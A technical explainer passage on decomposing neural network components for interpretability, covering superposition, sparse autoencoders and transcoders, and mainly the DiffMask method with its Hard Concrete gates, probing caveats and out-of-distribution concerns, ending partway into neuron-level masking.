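# Decomposing Neural Network Components into Interpretable Units: Differentiable Masks, Transcoders, Codebook Features and Softmax Linear Units

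## What is being decomposed, and when

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which researchers study the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it gets from its input to its output. Some of those numbers are parameters (also called weights), which stay fixed once training ends. The others are activations, the intermediate results that the network computes for each input. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the program's memory. A reader can't interpret a weight without knowing what the activations on either side of it stand for, just as they can't interpret a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for.

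An activation vector in a language model is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many for anyone to learn what it means by going through the possible values. Researchers therefore split it into pieces that they can study one at a time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) call this step decomposition in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers then describe what each piece does and test whether the description is right, and a poor decomposition undermines both of these later steps.

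*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, lists four ways to get more interpretable units. Differentiable masks learn which parts of its input or internal state a network doesn't need. Transcoders replace a single layer with a wide substitute in which most units are inactive at any one time. Codebook features restrict a layer's output to sums of a few vectors from a learned list. Softmax linear units change the function that a network's neurons compute, to try to make each neuron's role clearer.

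### The parts of a transformer

Most work on these methods concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes back by adding to it.

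Two sorts of component do the reading and writing. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the vector at "the dog" earlier in the sentence. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each position separately. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one block of a transformer computes

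$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where each head $h$ also has access to the vectors at earlier positions. The MLP layer itself is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the residual vector into a longer vector with one entry per neuron. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry by itself. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Finally $W_{\text{out}}$ brings the result back to the size of the residual stream. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the same formula reads

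$$\text{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_i a_i w_i.$$

So a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it. Anyone who wants to understand a neuron has to find out which inputs make $a_i$ large and also what adding $w_i$ does further on. (Many newer models compute $a_i$ as a product of two terms, which lets it take large negative values too. The sum keeps its form.)

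One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

### Why neurons look like the natural units

A transformer's residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't favor any particular choice of axes. We can rotate every residual vector by a matrix $R$ and compensate by replacing each $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}R^{-1}$ and each $W_{\text{out}}$ with $RW_{\text{out}}$, and adjusting everything else that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way. The network's outputs stay the same, but the coordinates of the residual vectors change. So there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate, such as coordinate 17, to mean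 anything.

The same trick fails inside an MLP layer, because $\sigma$ acts along particular axes. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the basis of MLP activations privileged. A privileged basis encourages training to align meaningful properties with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

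The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary in theory, but in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined evidence that the coordinates are not arbitrary in real models. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

Researchers call these meaningful properties features, though the word has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They also assume that networks represent features as directions. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two directions.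 A neuron that stands for one feature is the special case in which the feature's direction runs along an axis.

### Neurons with several jobs

Some neurons respond to a single property of the input. Image models, for example, contain neurons that detect curves, and the evidence for a few of these is very thorough. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties, so knowing that one is active tells us little about which property is present. The paper on softmax linear units gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

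The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

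Three features in two dimensions are enough to see the mechanism. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, a matrix $W$ squeezes a list of feature strengths $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$, and the model then tries to recover the list as $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. Set $b$ to zero and point the three features 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

$$W_1 = (1, 0), \quad W_2 = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}), \quad W_3 = (-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}).$$

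Any two of these directions have a dot product of −½. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, then $W^{T}h$ is (1, −½, −½). ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the model recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the model recovers (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, their directions sum to zero and the model outputs (0, 0, 0).

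Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, then among inputs with at least one feature, about 1% have more than one. A model that gave features 1 and 2 an axis each and dropped feature 3 would be wrong on about a third of the inputs with at least one feature. The arrangement also makes the coordinates polysemantic. The first coordinate of $h$ is 1 for feature 1 and −½ for each of the others, so it responds to all three.

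Trained toy models behave in much this way. With five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a model trained on dense data (most features present most of the time) gave each of the two most important features its own axis and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. This requires a nonlinear step, because a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with equally important features. It distinguishes partial representation, in which directions overlap but some features are still missing, from full representation, in which every feature has a direction.

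All of this uses synthetic data, and the toy-model paper says that how far it generalizes to real networks is very unclear. Recent work also challenges the hypothesis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples in image models. He roughly estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, though he acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neither finding rules out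 polysemantic neurons, since a neuron can still do different things on different inputs, which makes it hard to give each neuron a single label.

### Sparsity, ablation and faithfulness

A vector is sparse when few of its entries are active, meaning non-zero. The two usual measures are L0, the number of non-zero entries, and L1, the sum of the entries' absolute values. The vector (0, 3, 0, 0.5) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. People generally care about L0, since it is the number of units someone has to look at. But training works by adjusting parameters in whatever direction lowers a penalty, and L0 doesn't provide one. Shrinking 0.5 to 0.4 leaves L0 at 2, and it drops to 1 only when the entry reaches zero. L1 falls smoothly as entries shrink, so it is easier to optimise, but it also penalises large activations that ought to be large.

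Ablation means removing a unit, or replacing its value with a baseline, to see how the output changes. The choice of baseline matters because setting a vector to zero, for example, assumes that zero carries no information. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull et al., 2020) avoids this assumption by learning the replacement vector.

Researchers also use ablation to measure whether neurons are sparse in practice. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and tested 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed per token fell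 from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size grew, but the number needed, which is what a person tracing a computation has to deal with, rose about twentyfold.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that the network performs. De Cao and colleagues distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Human annotators can mark the words that justify an answer, but this isn't evidence that the model relied on those words. Dunefsky and colleagues measure the faithfulness of a stand-in, such as a transcoder, by swapping it into the network and recording how much the loss rises. This test is useful but limited, because a stand-in could produce nearly the same outputs through a different computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* points out that researchers also use the term differently. Some require an explanation to reproduce everything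 the model does, including its errors, while others require only the parts that help the model perform well.

The yardstick for several of these methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide network that reconstructs an activation vector $x$ from a few active features. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it computes feature activations $f(x)$, rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x}$, and trains on a loss that trades accuracy against sparsity:

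$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to an MLP layer with 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors, and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features. The reconstruction is never exact, and in large models the gap is serious. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting an SAE-style dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. SAEs may also not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain MLP neurons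 are as sparse a set of features as SAEs supply.

### Before training ends, or after

Post hoc decomposition, such as training an SAE, breaks an already trained network into interpretable units without changing its weights. Built-in interpretability means choosing the architecture or the training so that the network's own units are easier to interpret.

Differentiable masks and transcoders are post hoc in this strict sense. De Cao and colleagues train only a small interpreter network and a baseline vector. Their masks select among units the model already has, namely input tokens and hidden states. A transcoder instead creates new units. It resembles an SAE, except that it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can substitute it for that layer in a copy of the network, leaving the original unchanged.

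Codebook features, by contrast, involve changing the model's own weights. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) insert codebooks into a pretrained model and then fine-tune it. When they kept the original weights fixed and trained only the codes, performance was significantly worse, so the method relies partly on changing those weights. Softmax linear units require a larger change, because they replace the activation function in every MLP layer, and Elhage and colleagues trained new models from scratch with this replacement.

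| Method | Input | Unit | What is trained | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable masks | Hidden states of the model | An input token or hidden state, kept or masked | A small interpreter network and a baseline vector | Unchanged |
| Transcoders | The input to an MLP layer | A feature | A wide, sparse stand-in for the layer | Unchanged |
| Codebook features | The output of an attention head or MLP layer | A code | The codebooks and the network together | Altered by fine-tuning |
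| Softmax linear units | The inputs to an MLP layer's neurons | A neuron | The whole network, from scratch | None: the network is new |

People often group the four methods together. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* calls them "primarily post-hoc", but adds that developers could build them into a network during pretraining with an extra loss term. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between them, counting transcoders among the methods for taking trained networks apart and discussing codebooks and softmax linear units under intrinsic interpretability. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) also lists those two as interpretable by construction.

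That sorting is better because it determines which network an explanation describes. Someone with doubts about a particular deployed model can train masks or transcoders on that model. A codebook explains a fine-tuned version of the model, so the explanation misses whatever fine-tuning changed in the original. With softmax linear units, there is no earlier model to explain, because a developer has to choose them before training begins.

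## Differentiable masks: learning what a model can do without

Differentiable masks grew out of erasure, an older form of ablation. If removing part of the input leaves the prediction unchanged, that part counts as irrelevant. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed erasure as a general way to interpret neural networks and applied it to words, hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors. Erasure guarantees that the model can't rely on a removed word, whereas a heatmap of gradients or attention weights can give a low score to a word the model relied on.

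### Why erasure falls short

Finding the smallest set of words that preserves a prediction means searching through subsets, and a sentence of 25 words has about 33.5 million of them. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks when removed inputs take fixed baseline values, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding a set reasonably close to the smallest is NP-hard. People therefore use shortcuts, such as removing one word at a time, but these can mislead. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a positive prediction, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

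Erasure's other fault, which De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias, would remain even with unlimited computing power. They illustrate it with a model that decides whether a sequence of digits has more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8 3 8 1 5 8, the answer is yes. The answer for a lone 8 is also yes, so erasure keeps a single 8 and removes the rest. But a model that gets more than 99% of test sequences right has to count both digits. Erasure finds a subset that *could* have produced the answer, which tells us little about how the model did produce it.

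Something similar happens with real text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from questions about short passages. One question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage said that the Broncos practiced at Stanford University and the Panthers at San Jose State. After they cut the question to "Where did practice Super?", the model still answered Stanford University with about 90% confidence. People's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 81 on the full questions to 32 on the shortened ones. De Cao and colleagues ran an exact search on the same example that could also delete words from the passage, and it kept essentially just the answer.

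Feng and colleagues argue that the model stays confident on nonsense because it was never trained to be uncertain about it. When they fine-tuned the model to be uncertain about shortened questions, the average shortened question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Misplaced confidence is therefore part of the problem, but it can't be all of it. The digit counter is correct to answer "yes" for a lone 8, so erasure would mislead us even about a model that behaved perfectly on every input.

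### Predicting the mask instead of searching for it

DiffMask, a method from De Cao and colleagues, replaces the search with a small trained network that predicts which tokens the model can do without. It produces a mask based on the layers up to layer $\ell$ as follows.

1. Run the model on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Keep the output $y$ and the hidden states $h^{(0)}, \dots, h^{(\ell)}$, where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedded input.
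2. At each layer $k$ from 0 to $\ell$, give a small classifier the hidden state of token $i$ together with the token's embedding. The classifier outputs a "vote" $v_i^{(k)}$, where zero means "mask this token".
3. Multiply the votes to get the mask, $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$. A single zero at any layer is enough to remove the token.
4. Replace masked tokens with a learned baseline vector $b$, using $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$.
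5. Run the model again on $\hat{x}$ and compare the new output $\hat{y}$ with $y$.

Each layer has its own classifier, with one hidden layer a quarter as wide as the model's hidden state. Training adjusts only the classifiers' parameters, written $\phi$, and the baseline $b$.

The baseline matters because a vector of zeros isn't neutral to a language model. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed random words from film-review sentences in several ways and measured how much accuracy BERT (an early transformer language model) lost. Replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than replacing them with the special token that BERT's pretraining uses for hidden words. They didn't test learned baselines, but the result supports De Cao and colleagues' decision to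 avoid zeros.

Spreading the work of explanation over a dataset in this way is called amortization. Once the masker is trained, new inputs need no search. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits Dabkowski and Gal with pioneering the idea in 2017, before DiffMask, for image classifiers. They used a separate network that takes an image and outputs a mask over its pixels. DiffMask's classifiers instead take the hidden states of the model under study as input, so a researcher can compare the masks based on layers 3 and 15 to see at what depth a token becomes dispensable.

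### The objective

No one can label the correct mask in advance, so De Cao and colleagues borrow the goal of erasure. They minimise the number of tokens that remain,

$$\mathcal{L}_0(\phi, b \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0],$$

subject to a limit on how far the output may move:

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_0(\phi, b \mid x) \quad \text{such that} \quad D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] \leq m \ \text{ for all } x \in \mathcal{D}.$$

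Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $m$ is the permitted margin, and $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. For the BERT models, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions match.

Optimising under a hard constraint like this is generally intractable for neural networks. A standard workaround, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price $\lambda \geq 0$:

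$$J(\phi, b, \lambda) = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \lambda \big( D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] - m \big) + \mathcal{L}_0(\phi, b \mid x) \Big].$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ and $b$ to make $J$ smaller, and $\lambda$ to make it larger. When the outputs differ by more than $m$, training raises $\lambda$, which penalizes the difference more heavily and leads the classifiers to keep more tokens. When they differ by less than $m$, training lowers $\lambda$ and the classifiers can mask more. Since one $\lambda$ covers the whole dataset, the limit holds on average at best, and individual inputs can exceed it.

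The margins are fairly loose. De Cao and colleagues set $m$ to 0.5 for sentiment classification and 1 for question answering. If the original model is certain of one class, the divergence is $-\ln \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the model gives that class after masking. A margin of 0.5 then lets $\hat{p}$ fall from 1 to about 0.61, so the top prediction would stay the same but the model could be less confident in it.

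### A gate that can reach exactly zero

Gradient descent can't optimize this objective directly, because neither an L0 count nor a classifier that outputs exactly 0 or 1 provides a useful gradient. One option is REINFORCE, which samples masks at random and makes the ones that did well more likely, but its gradient estimates are noisy. De Cao and colleagues instead use the Hard Concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) devised in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* to prune a network's weights during training.

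The trick is to draw a random number from a smooth distribution, stretch the distribution so that part of it falls below zero, and then clip. For each vote, draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s\,(r - l) + l, \qquad v = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})),$$

where $\text{sigmoid}(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The classifier supplies $\gamma$, called the location, and a higher $\gamma$ makes the gate more likely to stay open. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes $s$ towards 0 or 1. The endpoints $l$ and $r$ set the stretch. De Cao and colleagues use $\tau = 0.2$, $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1$.

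Suppose the classifier is undecided and outputs $\gamma = 0$. If we draw $u = 0.3$, then $s$ is about 0.014 and stretching turns it into −0.18, which the clip sets to exactly zero. If we draw $u = 0.6$, then $s$ is about 0.88 and the vote is 0.86, so most of the token gets through. The vote is non-zero whenever $s$ exceeds 1/6. Working backwards from there gives the formula of Louizos and colleagues:

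$$P(v \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\gamma - \tau \ln \frac{-l}{r}\right) = \text{sigmoid}(\gamma + 0.32).$$

This probability is 0.06 for $\gamma = -3$, 0.58 for $\gamma = 0$ and 0.995 for $\gamma = 5$. It changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so the *expected* number of open gates has a useful gradient even though the actual number doesn't. After training, DiffMask uses the probability of a non-zero gate as the token's score. Any non-zero value counts as keeping the token, because even a gate of 0.01 lets some information through.

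Training starts from a bias of 5, so the gates keep almost everything at first. De Cao and colleagues call this fundamental for good convergence, and later work also suggests that the starting point matters. *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to image transformers, where it masks patches of the image. If too many patches started out masked, the baseline never became useful and training ended up masking the whole image. Even with the best settings, some random starting points failed.

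### Masking hidden states

A variant of DiffMask identifies which hidden states at a layer still hold information that the rest of the network needs. It computes a mask $z^{(\ell)}$ from the states at layer $\ell$ alone, replaces the masked states with a layer-specific baseline $b^{(\ell)}$, and runs the remaining layers. It doesn't multiply votes from different layers, because it tests whether a state's usefulness can be predicted from the state itself.

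The two variants can give different results for the same token. BERT places a marker at the start of its input, whose final state feeds the classifier, and a separator at the end. In De Cao and colleagues' sentiment model, DiffMask discards both tokens when masking inputs but finds their hidden states the most important when masking hidden states. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can infer the markers' positions from other layers, and hypothesize that it uses the separator's position to gather information from the sentence.

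### The digit counter as a test

For most models nobody knows the true explanation, so a mask can't be checked against it. De Cao and colleagues therefore built a small model for the digit task whose true explanation they could work out. A feed-forward layer takes each digit together with the query (here, "8 and 1") and produces a state of only two numbers. A recurrent layer then processes these states in order and makes the decision. When the researchers plotted the states, those for digits in the query separated cleanly from the others. So the feed-forward layer picks out the query digits and the recurrent layer counts them, and a correct explanation should spread its weight evenly over the states for 8s and 1s.

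DiffMask matched the ground truth almost perfectly, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.00 (the range is 0 to about 0.69). Exact erasure and integrated gradients, a popular gradient method, both scored 0.27, and two methods that inject noise instead of erasing scored 0.18 and 0.24. The input masks also changed correctly with depth. At the embedding layer, DiffMask kept every digit, because nothing at that layer indicates which digits the query is about. One layer later, it kept only the 8s and 1s.

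DiffMask avoids keeping a lone 8 because its classifier looks at one digit's state at a time. Every 8 in the sequence has the same state, so the classifier can't keep one and drop the others. Nor can it drop all the 1s, because it also has to work on sequences where the 1s outnumber the 8s. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) tested this reasoning on a similar counting task with colored edges in a graph. Most of the improvement over erasure search came from sharing the classifier across examples. Masks from a shared classifier scored an F1 of 99.4 against the known answer, compared with 41.2 for masks optimised separately for each example and 28.6 for erasure search.

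The digit task suits DiffMask rather well. The researchers chose an architecture that could not count in its first layer so that the ground truth would be clear, and the states the classifier had to tell apart were already linearly separable. Computations in large language models are not so neatly separated.

### Sentiment and question answering

De Cao and colleagues next checked whether their training procedure finds good masks. They switched amortization off and optimised a separate mask for each sentence, so that the correct answer would be the one exact erasure gives. The model was a small recurrent sentiment classifier, and they used only sentences of up to 25 words because exact search is too slow for longer ones. DiffMask, which uses Hard Concrete gates, found an optimal mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE. Token-level F1 scores against the exact solution were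 81 for DiffMask and 74 for REINFORCE. Later results suggest that gradients may not be the best way to search for masks. When Hase and colleagues limited each method to about 1,000 passes through BERT, a gradient search did worse than picking subsets at random and keeping the best one, on all five datasets in their main comparison.

With amortization back on, the team turned to a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

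| | F1 on the validation set | Share masked |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.9% | none |
| Input tokens masked | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| Hidden states masked | 38.9% | 67.6% |

The model can evidently lose a great deal without getting worse at the task. However, the F1 score compares predictions with human labels, not with the model's original predictions. Since the score changed, the masked model must have made different predictions for some sentences. Measuring how often the masked and unmasked models agree would have tested faithfulness more directly.

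The masks look sensible. DiffMask dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation and kept adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive or negative words through more layers than neutral ones. The standard deviation of its scores over five runs with different random seeds was only 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states. The researchers also knew in advance that BERT's final decision depends on the last hidden state of the opening marker, and DiffMask gave that state the highest score in 99% of validation sentences, against 71% for one of the noise-based methods.

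The most striking results come from a 24-layer BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. On the Broncos question, the passage also mentions the Santa Clara Marriott, where the team stayed. DiffMask keeps this plausible wrong answer until layers 13 to 16. Over the validation set, it usually keeps proper nouns until after layer 14, which makes sense because nouns and proper nouns make up 84% of the answers. It keeps words in the question for longer than words in the passage. Although punctuation is useless for sentiment classification, here it lasts past layer 17, perhaps because it marks where sentences end.

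In the upper layers, DiffMask masks more than 95% of tokens, and the model still gives its original answer more than 90% of the time. When BERT's original answer is wrong, DiffMask keeps the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that the right answer was still among the model's candidates.

### Does a mask show what the model "knows"?

De Cao and colleagues interpret these results as revealing what the network "knows" at each layer, and say that the model needs 13 to 16 layers to "realize" that the Marriott is irrelevant. This combines two claims with very different support. We can check whether BERT can do without the Marriott by masking it and running the model. The claim that layer 16 contains this information is an inference from what a trained classifier could predict.

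Such a classifier is a probe, a small model trained to read a property off another model's hidden states. But probes can learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from a language model's states. They also used a control task that gave every word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The larger probe's high score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about the language model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, also warns that a probe's performance may reflect the probe more than the model.

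DiffMask's classifiers also have one hidden layer, with 192 units for the smaller BERT and 256 for the larger. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than necessary, and got more trustworthy results with as few as 10. De Cao and colleagues report that other classifier designs gave much the same results, but they did not run a control task.

At the embedding layer, BERT hasn't computed anything yet, so whatever DiffMask drops there must reflect what its classifier learned from the dataset. On SQuAD, it drops conjunctions at that layer, on average. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT can fill in such words from context because of its pretraining. That may well explain why dropping them is harmless, but the classifier drops them because it learned that words like "and" rarely matter.

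I think this suggests that it's better to read the layer-by-layer plots for what changes between layers. A classifier given only the word "Marriott" can't determine whether this particular question is about hotels. If it can at layer 16, the extra information came from BERT. But a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, which *Excess Separability* (2026) describes as the consensus. For example, BERT might encode the answer at layer 10 in a form that the classifier can't read until layer 13.

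None of this shows that BERT *uses* the information, either. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that probing can't determine whether a model needs a property for its task. DiffMask does better than an ordinary probe because its training signal comes from rerunning the model, not from human labels. But the rerun only tests whether BERT's answer depends on the word "Marriott". Testing whether the answer depends on BERT having ruled the Marriott out would require altering the hidden states at layer 16 to remove that information, then checking whether the answer changed.

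Hindsight bias may also return near the top of the network. The defense that Schlichtkrull and colleagues give for their masks applies to DiffMask as well. The classifier shares its parameters across the dataset and gets no look-ahead, so it can use only what the model has computed so far. That works well for the digit counter, whose first layer does not yet contain the answer. By layer 20 of BERT, the hidden states may already contain it. A classifier that can read the answer there could keep it and discard most of the evidence, as erasure did.

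Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train the masker together with the model that predicts from the masked input, and showed that the mask itself can encode the prediction. On images of handwritten digits, one such method reached 96% accuracy while revealing a single pixel per image, because the masker had recognized the digit and used the pixel's *position* as a code for it. Such encoding is difficult to detect from outside. Jethani and colleagues proposed a test for it, but *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) then constructed explanations that encode the prediction and still pass the test.

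DiffMask is much less exposed to this problem, since the model under study is frozen and can't learn a code. Only the baseline vector could learn one. In an ablation, De Cao and colleagues optimised masks and baselines for one example at a time, and the method masked every hidden state at every layer because it had learned a baseline tailored to that example. Sharing one baseline across thousands of examples prevents this, because the baseline can't encode the answer to each of them.

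### Inputs the model never trained on

Freezing the model also has a drawback. BERT never trained on passages in which a learned vector replaces 95% of the words, so its behavior on them may be partly arbitrary. Hase and colleagues argue that explanations built on such inputs depend on arbitrary factors like the random seed used in training the model, while people expect explanations to reflect what the model learned from data. DiffMask's stability over five runs doesn't address this problem if all the runs explained the same trained BERT.

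Hase and colleagues compared ordinary BERT models with versions also trained on heavily masked inputs. On a dataset of sentence pairs, random search could find small subsets of words that left an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full input did. For the models with the extra training, the best subsets left them 15 points less confident than the full input did. So at least on that dataset, small sufficient subsets were easy to find partly because ordinary models behave oddly on masked text.

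The learned baseline is De Cao and colleagues' main protection here, but it is only partial. They optimise it to preserve the model's output, which doesn't ensure that a masked passage resembles ordinary text. Hase and colleagues recommend training on masked inputs, which lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points on average. But this produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain a model that is already deployed.

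DiffMask's masks are most reliable for showing what a model can do without. When Nalmpantis and colleagues deleted image patches from the lowest score to the highest, their version of DiffMask changed the model's output less than three rival methods did. When they deleted the highest-scoring patches first, two of the rivals were better at finding the most important patches, because a nearly binary mask doesn't rank the patches it keeps. They also trained an image transformer to count the red squares in a three-by-three grid. The model can get the count from the red squares alone, or from the other squares alone by subtracting from nine. Keeping either set satisfies DiffMask's objective, so the mask doesn't show which set the model counts.

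## From masking inputs to masking neurons, connections and weights

DiffMask combines Hard Concrete gates, an L0 count and a limit on how much the output may change. This method works just as well when each gate controls a neuron or an attention head instead of an input. It then identifies which components the model needs rather than which inputs.

The researcher then has to decide what to put in place of anything a closed gate removes, and whether to learn one mask for a whole task or predict a new one for each input.

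| Gate on | What replaces a removed unit | One mask per |
|---|---|---|
| Token or hidden state (DiffMask) | A learned baseline vector | Input |
| Neuron | A learned value | Task |
| Attention head | Usually zero | Task |
| Connection between components | The signal from an altered input | Task |
| Piece of a weight matrix | A varying fraction of the piece | Input and token position |

A single mask for a whole task needs no classifier, so there is no risk that a classifier has learned the answer by itself. But such a mask can't show whether different examples rely on different parts of the network.

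### Neurons

In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) applied the method to an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. LSTMs are recurrent networks that transformers have since largely replaced in language modeling. They replaced as few units as possible to change the model's output in one specific way, whereas DiffMask aims to preserve the output.

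Given a sentence with the subject "doctors", the model prefers the verb "admire" to "admires". The method alters the hidden state $h$ at the subject,

$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \odot h + m \odot b,$$

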